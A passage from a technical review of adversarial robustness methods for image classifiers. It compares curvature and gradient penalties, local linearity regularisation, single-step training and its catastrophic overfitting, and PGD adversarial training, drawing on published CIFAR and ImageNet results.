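| WideResNet-28-10, PGD | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

Gradient masking does not explain much of this gain. Increasing the attack on the larger network to 100 steps lowered accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%, and accuracy was 44.5% under SPSA, an attack that uses no gradients.

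Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that lower curvature is a driving cause of robustness. Their experiment supports a causal role, since CURE gets most of the benefit of adversarial training without training the network to classify perturbed pictures. It still trails adversarial training by 7.4 points on the smaller network and 4.4 on the larger one. They attribute this gap to higher-order effects or poorly chosen settings.

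CURE isn't strictly local either. Its step h has an L2 length of 1.5. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, as the paper states, the step changes each of the 3,072 values by only 0.03. If they run from 0 to 1, it changes each by about 6.9/255, just under the attack budget. The second range fits better with the paper's stated aim of measuring larger-scale changes in the gradient.

### Penalising departures from linearity

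CURE checks the loss surface in one direction and at one distance. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, search the whole allowed region for the point where the first-order prediction is most wrong:

γ(ε, x) = max |L(x + δ) − L(x) − δᵀ∇L(x)| over ‖δ‖_∞ ≤ ε

This γ is a measured quantity, unlike the weight γ in CURE. The triangle inequality then limits the harm any attack can do:

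|L(x + δ) − L(x)| ≤ |δᵀ∇L(x)| + γ(ε, x)

For the two example losses at a distance of 0.1, the right-hand side is 0 + 0.5 for the curve and 0.2 + 0 for the line, so the bound is exact in both cases. Local linearity regularisation (LLR) adds both terms to the loss:

L(x) + λγ(ε, x) + μ|δ*ᵀ∇L(x)|

where δ* is the perturbation at which the search found the largest departure from linearity. Under some approximations, Qin and colleagues show that penalising γ alone is enough to control the adversarial loss, but the gradient term helped in practice on some datasets, especially ImageNet.

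The search for δ* resembles the attack in adversarial training but needs fewer steps. LLR also has to evaluate the network on perturbed images, so it lacks the main feature of a Jacobian penalty, which is that it uses only unaltered inputs.

Qin and colleagues compared several methods on CIFAR-10, using the same WideResNet-28-8 architecture and a perturbation limit of 8/255. Their strongest attack, multi-targeted, takes each wrong class in turn and searches for a perturbation that raises its logit above the correct one. The attack succeeds if any of these searches does.

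| Training | Clean accuracy | Weak 20-step attack | Strong untargeted attack | Multi-targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.11% | 56.76% | 53.96% | 48.79% |
| TRADES | 87.40% | 51.63% | 50.46% | 49.48% |
| CURE | 84.31% | 48.56% | 47.28% | 45.43% |
| LLR | 86.83% | 54.24% | 52.99% | 51.13% |

The ranking depends on the attack. Adversarial training has the highest accuracy under the two weaker attacks, but its accuracy drops eight points from the weakest attack to the strongest. LLR drops three points and ranks first under the strongest attack. On a deeper network, LLR reached 52.81% accuracy under the multi-targeted attack, compared with 50.53% for TRADES and 49.79% for adversarial training. On ImageNet, Qin and colleagues report 47% for LLR at a perturbation size of 4/255, measured on the first 1,000 test images.

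These leads are modest, and the comparison predates AutoAttack. But making the loss more linear should help gradient-based attacks find the adversarial examples that exist, so it is encouraging that the method's accuracy drops only slightly under stronger attacks.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Adversarial training can fail because of the same approximation if its attack takes only one step. Developers use single-step training because it is much faster than PGD training, but it is prone to a sudden collapse called catastrophic overfitting, unlike robust overfitting, which is gradual. According to *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026), accuracy under PGD drops to almost zero within a few epochs, while accuracy under FGSM rises sharply and can exceed clean accuracy.

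Qin and colleagues tracked γ during adversarial training on CIFAR-10. It stayed around 0.1 with four or more attack steps but reached about 10 with one or two, which is a very large error for a prediction of cross-entropy loss. A network trained against a weak attack can lower its training loss by curving the loss surface so that the attack produces a harmless perturbation.

As a second example, suppose the loss along the FGSM direction rises by 200t(0.1 − t) and the budget is 0.1. The rise is 0.5 halfway along but zero at the end. FGSM steps straight to the end, so training there does not penalise the hump in the middle, which PGD can find. A gradient penalty would act on this hump because the slope at x is 20, but it would miss the 50t² curve, whose slope at x is zero. This difference fits the results of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, whose gradient penalty needed no random starting noise,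 while single-step training fails without it.

Teymourian and colleagues observed humps of this kind in a collapsed network trained at 8/255. They moved test images various distances along the FGSM direction, including backwards. Accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 and −6/255 but stayed high at 6/255 and −2/255. They call this epsilon overfitting, since the network does well only at particular step lengths.

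The Hessian also provides a warning sign. Teymourian and colleagues take the cosine between the gradient at the starting point and the gradient at the perturbed picture. To second order, for a step of size α in direction v, the cosine falls below one by

(α²/2) · ‖part of Hv perpendicular to g‖² / ‖g‖²

CURE penalises the same kind of product, Hv. Single-step training already computes the first gradient and can obtain the second by extending the weight update's backward pass to the input, so monitoring the cosine between them adds almost no computation. In one run, the cosine began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged.

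Their training method, SORA, uses a related measure of linearity to limit the attack's step size, allowing longer steps where the loss is nearly linear and shorter ones where it curves. It then draws a random step up to that limit for each pixel value. Teymourian and colleagues report that SORA consistently prevented collapse with one fixed choice of settings. Other remedies include adding random noise before the step and GradAlign, a 2020 method that penalises differences in direction between gradients at neighbouring points.

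### Recent results for single-step training

In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, Mehouachi and Jabari (2025) instead change the norm of the training attack. For each image, they choose an exponent p and take the step that is optimal to first order under an Lp limit. As p grows, this becomes the FGSM step, which changes every pixel by the same amount. At smaller p, pixels with small gradients change less.

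Mehouachi and Jabari choose p from the participation ratio, (‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂)², which estimates how many entries of the gradient g matter. It is 1 if a single entry is non-zero and d if all d entries have the same size. The cosine between the gradient and its signs is the square root of this ratio divided by d. If only a tenth of the entries matter, the cosine is 0.32, so the FGSM step points 72° away from the gradient. They found that the ratio dropped sharply as networks collapsed, so their method lowers p when the ratio falls.

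The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs. N-FGSM adds stronger noise than the ordinary random start and doesn't clip the result back to the budget.

| Budget | FGSM | FGSM with random start | N-FGSM | Lp-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 74.72% | 71.47% | 73.14% | 76.14% |
| 4/255 | 61.58% | 54.85% | 59.81% | 62.12% |
| 8/255 | 0.00% | 35.77% | 41.65% | 42.43% |
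| 12/255 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 30.17% | 32.13% |
| 16/255 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 22.50% | 25.89% |

Plain FGSM training works well at small budgets and fails completely at larger ones, as one would expect if the cause is a linear approximation used beyond the range where it is accurate. Clean accuracy does not reveal this failure. The collapsed network at 8/255 had the highest clean accuracy of the four, 84.89%. On ImageNet, FGSM training reached 38.21% accuracy under 50-step PGD at 2/255, slightly more than Lp-FGSM. At 6/255, it reached 0.08%, while Lp-FGSM reached 19.79%.

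The figure for random starts at 8/255 is less certain, because another table in the same paper gives 0.00% under 50-step PGD for the same method and budget. That table also lists a different clean accuracy, so the two figures evidently come from different training runs.

Part of the stability of Lp-FGSM may come from a weaker attack, because an Lp limit of ε is stricter than an L-infinity limit of ε. With p = 32 on CIFAR-10, a change spread evenly over the picture can alter each value by at most 0.78ε. Shorter steps stay closer to the region where the linear approximation holds.

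A score of zero also depends on when training stops. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, trained the same ResNet-18 with over twenty methods under the same settings, and tested the checkpoint from each run that did best against ten-step PGD on held-out pictures. Plain FGSM training reached 37.28% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, presumably because this rule picks a checkpoint from before any collapse. PGD training with weight averaging reached 50.49%, GradAlign 47.99%, and the best single-step methods about 50%.

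According to Mehouachi and Jabari, most of the leading single-step methods start the attack away from the clean image and penalise differences between the logits at the starting point and at the perturbed point. When they added both features to Lp-FGSM, its benchmark score rose from 46.77% to 49.62%. With the same additions but a plain FGSM step, one of three runs still collapsed.

Even methods designed to keep the loss linear can fail. ELLE, a later local-linearity penalty for single-step training, averaged 32.46% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 25.27 points over three runs. Those numbers fit two runs at about 47% and one at about 3%. Under 50-step PGD, the average was 47.19% and the standard deviation 8.82 points, which suggests that the failed run still scored about 37%. If so, PGD failed to reveal most of the loss of robustness. NuAT had the highest single-step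 score on CIFAR-10, 50.10%, but scored only 14.41% on CIFAR-100.

### Why the activation function matters for gradient penalties

Training with a gradient penalty requires differentiating the gradient, which is a problem for ReLU networks. A ReLU unit outputs its input a if a is positive and zero otherwise, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at a = 0. Smooth alternatives such as GeLU, SiLU and softplus have a similar shape, but their slopes change gradually.

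Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested how much this matters in a controlled experiment on ImageNet. They replaced every ReLU in a ResNet-50 that others had trained with GeLU or SiLU. The swap reduced clean accuracy to 0%, so they retrained each version, including the unchanged ReLU network, for three epochs. They then trained copies of each for 50 epochs with either three-step PGD training or a penalty on the L1 norm of the loss-input gradient, using the same recipe and penalty weights throughout. They evaluated the networks using AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of 4/255.

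| Activation | Gradient penalty: clean | Gradient penalty: AutoAttack | Adversarial training: clean | Adversarial training: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GeLU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

GeLU raised robust accuracy by about 23 points with the gradient penalty and by one point with adversarial training. The gap between the two defences shrank from almost 25 points to less than three.

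Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues propose an explanation based on optimisation. Gradient descent relies on the derivative to approximate how a small change in the weights alters the objective. In a ReLU network, the input gradient can jump when a unit switches on or off, so this approximation can fail for a penalty on that gradient.

For a single ReLU unit with pre-activation a = ux + b, the squared slope with respect to x is u² when the unit is on and zero when it is off. Its derivative with respect to the bias b is zero in both states, even though lowering b far enough would turn the unit off and remove the penalty. With softplus, whose slope rises smoothly from 0 to 1, the same derivative is 0.25 at a = 0 and u = 1, so gradient descent on the penalty lowers b.

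The ReLU network failed to train at all, reaching only 16.94% accuracy on clean pictures. This favours the optimisation account over another possible explanation, hidden curvature. If the penalty had flattened the network at the training pictures but left steep rises nearby, the network should have classified clean pictures well and failed only under attack.

ReLU networks may still benefit from such penalties, because Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues kept the penalty weight that suited smooth networks. CURE also differentiates input gradients, and it worked on standard ResNets, which normally use ReLU. Roth and colleagues also trained ReLU networks with their spectral penalty, but apparently in a version that avoids differentiating a gradient by comparing outputs at two points.

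### Adaptive optimisers and warm-up

Smooth activations alone did not prevent training from collapsing. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that it still collapsed on smooth networks if the optimiser was non-adaptive or the initial learning rate was too high. This happens because the initial penalty is so large. On ImageNet validation images, the average L1 norm of the loss-input gradient was 3,013 for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 57 for an adversarially trained one. An ordinarily trained network therefore starts with a penalty perhaps fifty times larger than it should end with, and the penalty changes drastically in the first updates.

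Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues recommend the adaptive optimiser Adam, which divides each weight's update by a running measure of its recent gradients, so a huge penalty doesn't automatically produce a huge step. They also began with a warm-up learning rate of only 10⁻⁵. With these choices, their penalty also came close to adversarial training on a Swin Transformer, which uses smooth activations by default. They suggest that the wrong optimiser may have contributed to the poor results of earlier gradient penalties. CURE's training had similar safeguards: Adam, learning rates of at most 10⁻⁴, and a distance h that grew from zero over the first five epochs.

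### How sharply an activation should bend

If smoothness helps, the smoothest activation might seem the best choice. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, found otherwise for adversarial training. They used a family of functions with an adjustable sharpness α. Its simplest member is

(1/α) log(1 + exp(αx))

which is softplus at α = 1 and approaches ReLU as α grows. Its largest second derivative, at x = 0, is α/4. Two other members of the family have peaks of α/2 and α.

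Yu and colleagues varied α and measured accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Robustness rose with the largest second derivative, peaked when that derivative was between 4 and 10, and then declined. When the derivative's maximum was below about 15, the curves for the three members nearly coincided, so peak curvature mattered more than the exact shape. The range from 4 to 10 was also best for three adversarial training methods, including TRADES, and for both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They trained each setting only once, so small differences within that range may be noise.

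The usual smooth activations have much less curvature than this. The largest second derivative is 0.25 for softplus, 0.5 for SiLU and about 0.8 for GeLU. This may help explain why replacing ReLU with one of them does so little for adversarial training. In Qin and colleagues' tests on the deeper network, softplus raised the accuracy of adversarial training under the multi-targeted attack from 46.89% to 49.79%, but slightly lowered that of TRADES, from 50.84% to 50.53%.

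Yu and colleagues explain the peak by the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights. They argue that too little bending limits what the network can represent, and too much produces sharp minima that generalise poorly. Their measure of weight curvature was indeed lowest in the best range. Weight curvature differs from H, the curvature with respect to the input, and they did not test gradient or Jacobian penalties. A penalty that differentiates the input gradient may well need a smoother activation than adversarial training does, since SiLU, with a curvature of only 0.5, gave the best result in the ResNet-50 experiment.

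## Direct comparisons under strong attack, with their costs

Most of the penalties described so far were tested only against gradient-based attacks, and were often compared with weak adversarial training. Two studies used AutoAttack to test both training with a penalty on unaltered images and multi-step adversarial training, with very different results. Le and colleagues (posted March 2023, revised February 2024) found a Jacobian penalty less than half as robust as PGD training on CIFAR-10. In 2024, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that a gradient penalty came within five points of adversarial training on ImageNet.

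### A Jacobian penalty on small pictures

Le and colleagues trained a WideResNet-34-10 for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They penalised the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian with a weight of 0.02, estimating the norm from one random direction as Hoffman and colleagues had proposed. PGD training used ten steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. On Tiny-ImageNet they trained a smaller network, a PreActResNet-18, for 150 epochs. The AutoAttack column uses the L-infinity budget of 8/255, and L2-PGD is a PGD attack with an L2 budget of 128/255 (about 0.5).

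| Dataset | Training | Clean | AutoAttack | L2-PGD | SimBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Jacobian penalty | 84.99% | 20.54% | 60.98% | 71.20% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD training | 86.54% | 45.77% | 55.93% | 68.66% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 84.71% | 52.06% | 61.04% | 70.66% |
| CIFAR-100 | Jacobian penalty | 66.58% | 8.10% | 37.79% | 48.86% |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD training | 59.77% | 23.28% | 31.41% | 41.15% |
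| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 57.46% | 27.15% | 35.85% | 44.28% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Jacobian penalty | 47.65% | 0.19% | – | – |
| Tiny-ImageNet | PGD training | 33.81% | 8.98% | – | – |
| Tiny-ImageNet | TRADES | 35.91% | 8.28% | – | – |

On CIFAR-10, the penalised network and the TRADES network have nearly the same clean accuracy, but the penalised one is 31.5 points less robust. On the two harder datasets, the penalty keeps far more clean accuracy than adversarial training does. But on Tiny-ImageNet, AutoAttack makes the penalised network misclassify almost every image it had classified correctly.

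The penalised network shows no sign of gradient masking. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 32.99% under FGSM and 22.67% under 20 steps of PGD. Increasing PGD to 100 steps lowered accuracy by only another 0.78 points, to 21.89%. Accuracy was higher, at 45.86%, under the gradient-free Square Attack with 1,000 queries.

If anything, the comparison overstates how well the penalty does relative to adversarial training. Le and colleagues tested every network after the last epoch, without early stopping, and by then robust overfitting had probably reduced the accuracy of the adversarially trained networks.

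### Where the Jacobian penalty came out ahead

The penalty beat PGD training against both L2-PGD and SimBA on both CIFAR datasets. SimBA is a black-box attack that changes the image along one randomly chosen direction at a time and keeps a change if it lowers the probability of the correct class.

On CIFAR-100, this lead comes from higher clean accuracy, since the penalised network lost 28.8 points under the L2 attack and the PGD-trained network lost 28.4. On CIFAR-10, the lead reflects greater robustness, as the penalised network lost 24.0 points under the same attack and the PGD-trained network lost 30.6. TRADES lost 23.7, about as little as the penalised network. The pattern was similar under SimBA on CIFAR-10, where the penalised network lost 13.8 points, the PGD-trained network 17.9 and TRADES 14.1, but all three defences withstood this attack fairly well.

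Why should a network hold up well against an L2 attack and badly against an L-infinity attack? The Frobenius norm measures sensitivity in Euclidean terms. Suppose that the correct class's lead depends linearly on the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture, with a gradient of length 1. That gradient could lie entirely on one value or spread evenly over all of them:

| Gradient | Fall in the lead, L2 budget of 0.5 | Fall in the lead, L-infinity budget of 8/255 |
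|---|---|---|
| All on one value | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| Spread evenly | 0.5 | 1.74 |

The Frobenius penalty is the same for both gradients, although an L-infinity attacker can do 55 times as much damage with the second. Adversarial training at 8/255 penalises the second much more heavily than the first.

Another possible explanation is distance. An L-infinity change of 8/255 can have an L2 norm of up to 1.74, well beyond the L2 budget, and a penalty at x constrains the network less further from x. An L2 attack of size 1.74 would help to separate the two explanations, but Le and colleagues report no such test. The results of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues are some evidence against the first explanation, since the L1 and L2 norms of the gradient rose and fell together in their networks.

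Le and colleagues also tested the defences on 1,000 images downloaded from outside the dataset, all in the ten CIFAR-10 classes. They used an online attacker, who sees the images one at a time and must immediately make a final decision on whether to attack each one. In the setting with the most attacks, the attacker fooled the penalised network 63.7% of the time, the PGD-trained network 51.4% and the TRADES network 46.9%. In the setting with the fewest attacks, the three rates were between 78% and 82%, too close to rank the defences.

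### A gradient penalty on ImageNet

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues penalised the L1 norm of the loss-input gradient and tested the result on a Swin-B, the base size of the Swin Transformer. They minimised

0.8 · L(x, y) + 1.2 · ε‖∇ₓL‖₁

with ε = 4/255 and with the gradient taken with respect to the original pixel values. Apart from the two weights, this is the first-order formula for the worst loss under an L-infinity attack. Dividing by 0.8 gives L + 1.5ε‖∇ₓL‖₁, the first-order estimate for a budget of 6/255. The penalty therefore aims at a larger budget than the one in the test. That makes sense if the first-order estimate is usually too low, as it was in the two-dimensional example.

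Adversarial training followed a strong published recipe with three PGD steps at 4/255. Both networks started from the same kind of checkpoint, trained normally on ImageNet by others, and were trained for 100 more epochs. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at three perturbation budgets.

| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
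| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial training | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

The gap is 0.42 points at 1/255, 1.18 at 2/255 and 4.54 at 4/255. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues note that the gaps at the two smaller budgets might be wider if adversarial training had used those budgets instead of 4/255. They also seem to have trained only one network per method, so the 0.42-point gap means little.

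For larger budgets they used 100-step PGD, because AutoAttack would have taken too long. The accuracy gap between the networks widened as the budget grew, but stayed below ten points up to 32/255. The penalised network stayed at roughly 10% accuracy or more up to 12/255, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. These figures somewhat overstate the robustness of both networks, because PGD is a weaker attack than AutoAttack. At 4/255, the penalised network scored about 54% under PGD, more than two points above its AutoAttack score.

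The widening gap suggests that the penalty controls the loss well near x and less well further away. To check this, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured the loss along a straight line from each clean picture to its attacked version. The adversarially trained network had the higher loss very close to the clean picture, but the penalised network had the higher loss further along. The penalised network's curvature was similar at the start but rose much faster. Over random pairs of points within 4/255, its average departure from linearity was more than twice that of the adversarially trained network (1.86 × 10⁻⁵ against 8.2 × 10⁻⁶). The ordinary network was far worse than either on both measures.

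The checks for gradient masking are better here than in any earlier test of such a penalty. Doubling the iterations of every part of AutoAttack except Square Attack raised its success rate by 0.02 points, and adding two more attacks raised it by 0.08. The penalised network kept 63.59% accuracy on adversarial examples made on the adversarially trained network, so these did less harm than examples made on the penalised network itself. If gradients were masked, the transferred examples would often do more harm.

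### What the two studies did differently

One study used a convolutional network on small images and the other used a transformer on large ones, and almost everything else differed too. The last column shows whether either study varied each factor.

| Factor | Le and colleagues | Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised quantity | squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian | L1 norm of the loss-input gradient | no |
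| Penalty weight | 0.02 only | 1.2, also 1.4 | second study only |
| Activation | ReLU, the default for this network | smooth | yes, on a ResNet-50 |
| Architecture | WideResNet-34-10 | Swin-B | partly |
| Starting point | apparently random weights | ordinary trained checkpoint | no |
| Optimiser | SGD with momentum, learning rate 0.1 | AdamW, small learning rate | yes, but without figures |
| Data and budget | CIFAR and Tiny-ImageNet, 8/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 | partly |

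CIFAR-10's small images and the budget of 8/255 cannot account for most of the disagreement. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested their gradient penalty on that dataset at that budget with a PreActResNet-18, a much smaller network than a WideResNet-34-10. It reached 39.60% accuracy under AutoAttack, almost twice the 20.54% of the Jacobian penalty.

In the same experiment, adversarial training reached 42.05% accuracy under attack, with a clean accuracy of 69.81% against 77.74% for the penalty. This baseline is poor, so the penalty's gain of eight points in clean accuracy for a loss of two and a half in robustness is less favourable than it looks. Gonçalves and colleagues trained a closely related network, a ResNet-18, with plain PGD, and it beat the gradient penalty on both clean accuracy (85.04%) and robustness (44.28%). The paper reporting the original experiment also lists its baseline's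 training budget as 4/255, half the budget in the test, though this may be a label left over from the ImageNet experiments.

The activation function is the only factor that has been tested in a controlled experiment. In the ResNet-50 experiment from the previous section, replacing ReLU with GeLU raised the penalty's robust accuracy by about 23 points. But the ReLU network in that experiment could not learn the task at all, whereas the ReLU WideResNet in Le and colleagues' study learned CIFAR-10 reasonably well and stayed vulnerable. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues do not say which activation their CIFAR-10 network, a PreActResNet-18, used, but that architecture normally has ReLU units. If they kept those, a gradient penalty can work fairly well without a smooth activation, at least on CIFAR-10.

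Penalty strength may connect these results. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues report that ReLU networks, non-adaptive optimisers and high learning rates cause problems at the penalty weights needed to compete with adversarial training. Le and colleagues used SGD with momentum, which is not adaptive, at a learning rate of 0.1, and very probably ReLU. Under those conditions, a penalty weight small enough for stable training may be too small to give much robustness. They tested the penalty on its own at only one weight, so their results cannot show whether this is the case.

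Their weight of 0.02 may also have been smaller than it looks. Their printed formula for the sampled estimate of the Frobenius norm, like that of Hoffman and colleagues, omits the factor K, the number of classes. If their program follows the printed formula, the true weight was 10 times smaller on CIFAR-10, 100 times smaller on CIFAR-100 and, if they kept the same setting, 200 times smaller on Tiny-ImageNet. The penalised network's clean accuracy was 1.6 points lower than the PGD-trained network's on CIFAR-10, but 6.8 points higher on CIFAR-100 and 13.8 points higher on Tiny-ImageNet. Its robust accuracy was 45%, 35% and 2% of the PGD-trained network's on the same three datasets. A penalty that weakens as the number of classes grows would produce this pattern, but harder datasets might also produce it without any error in the formula.

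A larger weight on the Jacobian penalty would have lowered clean accuracy further, even on CIFAR-10. The penalised network's 84.99% is already about ten points below what a wide network reaches with ordinary training, judging by the 95.2% that Mądry and colleagues report. The penalty reduced clean accuracy about as much as adversarial training usually does, but provided less than half the robustness.

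The low accuracy might be due to the random direction, since a single sample gives a noisy estimate. Le and colleagues also tried directions derived from adversarial examples, a component of their combined method. These raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 20.54% to 22.84% on CIFAR-10 and from 8.10% to 9.14% on CIFAR-100, leaving most of the gap to adversarial training.

Neither study compared the two penalised quantities with each other, though there are reasons to expect a difference. The L1 norm of the gradient matches an L-infinity attacker, while part of the Jacobian penalty's effect falls on classes that pose no threat and on images the network already classifies with confidence. In the early tests with DeepFool, however, Jakubovitz and Giryes found that the Jacobian penalty worked better.

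The transformer seems to matter less. Trained with the gradient penalty, the ResNet-50 with GeLU units came within 2.6 points of adversarial training, closer than the Swin-B did. The effect of the starting checkpoint is unknown. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues cite earlier work to argue that the checkpoint does not change results qualitatively, but that work concerned adversarial training. Results with a gradient penalty may depend more on the checkpoint, because the penalty can be very large in the first updates.

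The poor CIFAR results so far are evidence against one recipe for Jacobian regularisation, and the good ImageNet result supports a different penalty. Testing a Jacobian penalty on a WideResNet with smooth activations, an adaptive optimiser and a range of penalty weights would resolve much of this uncertainty.

### Related work from 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have published a replication of either comparison in 2025 or 2026. Martnishn's large 2026 experiment included a gradient penalty but no attacks.

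*DeepDefense* (Lin, Yeap and Kiringa, 2025) comes closest to a new comparison. Its penalty acts on the direction of the gradient rather than its size. In each of the first few layers, it encourages the activations to align with the gradient of the loss with respect to those activations. If the gradient at x is parallel to x, a small change at right angles to x does not alter the loss to first order.

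On a small CIFAR-10 network, Lin and colleagues report gains over adversarial training of up to 15.2% under Auto-PGD and 24.7% under FGSM. They trained the baseline on a mixture of clean and PGD-perturbed images and attacked only the test images that all the compared networks classified correctly, which hides any differences in clean accuracy. The alignment between gradients and activations is also much weaker on new images, with an average first-layer cosine of about 0.94 on training images but 0.54 on test images. At a cosine of 0.54, the component of the gradient perpendicular to the activations still has 84% of the gradient's length, so the argument for robustness applies only weakly to test images.

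### Clean accuracy against robust accuracy

A developer can trade clean accuracy for robustness by changing the penalty's weight. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained their penalised Swin-B for 30 more epochs at several weights, keeping the sum of the two weights at 2.

| Network | Clean | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty weight 1.2 | 77.78% | 51.58% |
| Penalty weight 1.4 | 76.20% | 52.48% |
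| Adversarial training | 77.20% | 56.12% |

(A figure caption in the same paper gives 76.28% for the clean accuracy at 1.4.) Raising the weight from 1.2 to 1.4 is a larger change than it looks, because the weight of the ordinary loss falls from 0.8 to 0.6 and the ratio of the first weight to the second therefore rises from 1.5 to 2.33. To first order, this is like training for a budget of 9.3/255 instead of 6/255. Clean accuracy fell by about 1.6 points and robustness rose by 0.9 points.

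With the Jacobian penalty, robust accuracy was highest at a weight of 1.4, so a larger weight would not have closed the remaining gap of 3.64 points to adversarial training. At that weight, adversarial training had both higher clean accuracy and higher robust accuracy. At 1.2, the penalised network was 0.58 points better than adversarial training in clean accuracy but 4.54 points worse in robust accuracy. By linear interpolation between the two penalised networks, one with the same clean accuracy as the adversarially trained network would have a robust accuracy of about 51.9%, which is 4.2 points lower than adversarial training.

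In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, TRADES gained more robustness than the penalty did for each point of clean accuracy lost. Raising the TRADES weight from 1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by 5.3 points and raised accuracy under 20-step PGD by 6.0 points. However, the two methods were tested on different datasets and against different attacks, and the penalty was measured near the end of its useful range, where any method gains little robustness for the accuracy it loses.

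The choice of adversarial training method also shifts the balance between clean and robust accuracy. In the experiments of Le and colleagues, TRADES had 1.8 points less clean accuracy than PGD training on CIFAR-10 and 6.3 points more robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, its clean accuracy was 2.3 points lower and its robust accuracy 3.9 points higher. On Tiny-ImageNet, by contrast, TRADES was 2.1 points more accurate on clean images and 0.7 points less accurate under AutoAttack. There is no trade-off curve for the Jacobian penalty under a strong attack, because the penalty's weight was never varied.

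### Training time

The main practical argument for a penalty is that it needs no attack during training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues counted the passes through the network for each batch, then timed them with the Swin-B on eight V100 GPUs.

| Training | Passes per batch | Seconds per batch | Relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 0.749 | 1 |
| Gradient penalty | 5 | 1.848 | 2.5 |
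| PGD with three steps | 8 | 2.943 | 3.9 |

Ordinary training runs one forward pass and one backward pass per batch. Each PGD step adds another of each, so three steps bring the total to eight passes. The gradient penalty needs a forward pass, a backward pass to the input, and a second backpropagation through both, which counts as three more passes and brings the total to five. The measured times follow these counts closely.

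Training with the penalty thus takes 63% as long as three-step adversarial training and achieves 92% of its robust accuracy. A full run of 100 epochs took about a week on those eight processors, so the penalty saves days of training.

The time saved depends heavily on the number of attack steps. Le and colleagues timed the training of their WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-100 with a single RTX 3090. An epoch took 1.63 minutes with ordinary training, 12.32 with ten-step PGD training and 16.42 with TRADES. At those rates, 100 epochs would take about 2.7, 20.5 and 27.4 hours respectively.

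Based on the number of passes, ten-step PGD training should take 11 times as long as ordinary training, but here it took only 7.6 times as long. One likely reason is that an attack step needs the gradient with respect to the image but not the weights. Skipping the weight gradients saves about a third of the work in each step, which would predict a factor of 7.7. If so, an efficient program could make three-step PGD training take about 3 times as long as ordinary training instead of 3.9, and the gradient penalty's advantage would shrink.

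Le and colleagues give no training time for the Jacobian penalty alone. They describe its overhead as marginal and cite Hoffman and colleagues, but Hoffman and colleagues measured a doubling of training time on a ResNet-18. Le and colleagues' combined method took 3.3 minutes per epoch longer than the most similar method without a penalty, about as long as two ordinary epochs. They attribute the difference to the penalty, so its overhead may be similar to or larger than what Hoffman and colleagues measured. On this evidence, a network with the penalty alone would train in roughly a third to a half of the time of ten-step PGD training.

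Single-step adversarial training needs only four passes by the same count, one fewer than the gradient penalty. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tried FGSM training with random starts on the Swin-B. Shortly before training collapsed, at epoch 43, the network was 0.8 points less robust under ten-step PGD than the one trained with the gradient penalty. By epoch 57, it scored 52% under FGSM but 9.78% under 100-step PGD. Training with the gradient penalty never collapsed in this way, which is an advantage over plain FGSM training. However, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues did not test the newer single-step methods designed to prevent collapse. The best of those in Pan and Yao's benchmark came within a point of PGD training.

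### Memory and tuning

Neither study reports memory use, so this comparison is based on how the calculations work. A gradient penalty requires differentiating the loss-input gradient with respect to the weights, so the program has to keep the intermediate results of both the forward pass and the first backward pass until the second backpropagation has used them. A PGD step can discard its intermediate results as soon as it has updated the image. Peak memory for PGD training should therefore be close to that of ordinary training, while a gradient penalty needs more memory but less time than PGD training.

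The extra memory remains manageable because the program computes only the product of the matrix of second derivatives with a single vector. It never builds the full matrix, which would have one entry for every pair of an input value and a weight. Lin and colleagues make the same point about their alignment penalty, which also requires second derivatives. They estimate that it needs computing resources in proportion to the size of the network, as ordinary training does, but with a larger constant. Memory was evidently not the limit in the Swin-B experiments, since Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used slightly larger batches for the gradient penalty (532 images) than for adversarial training (512).

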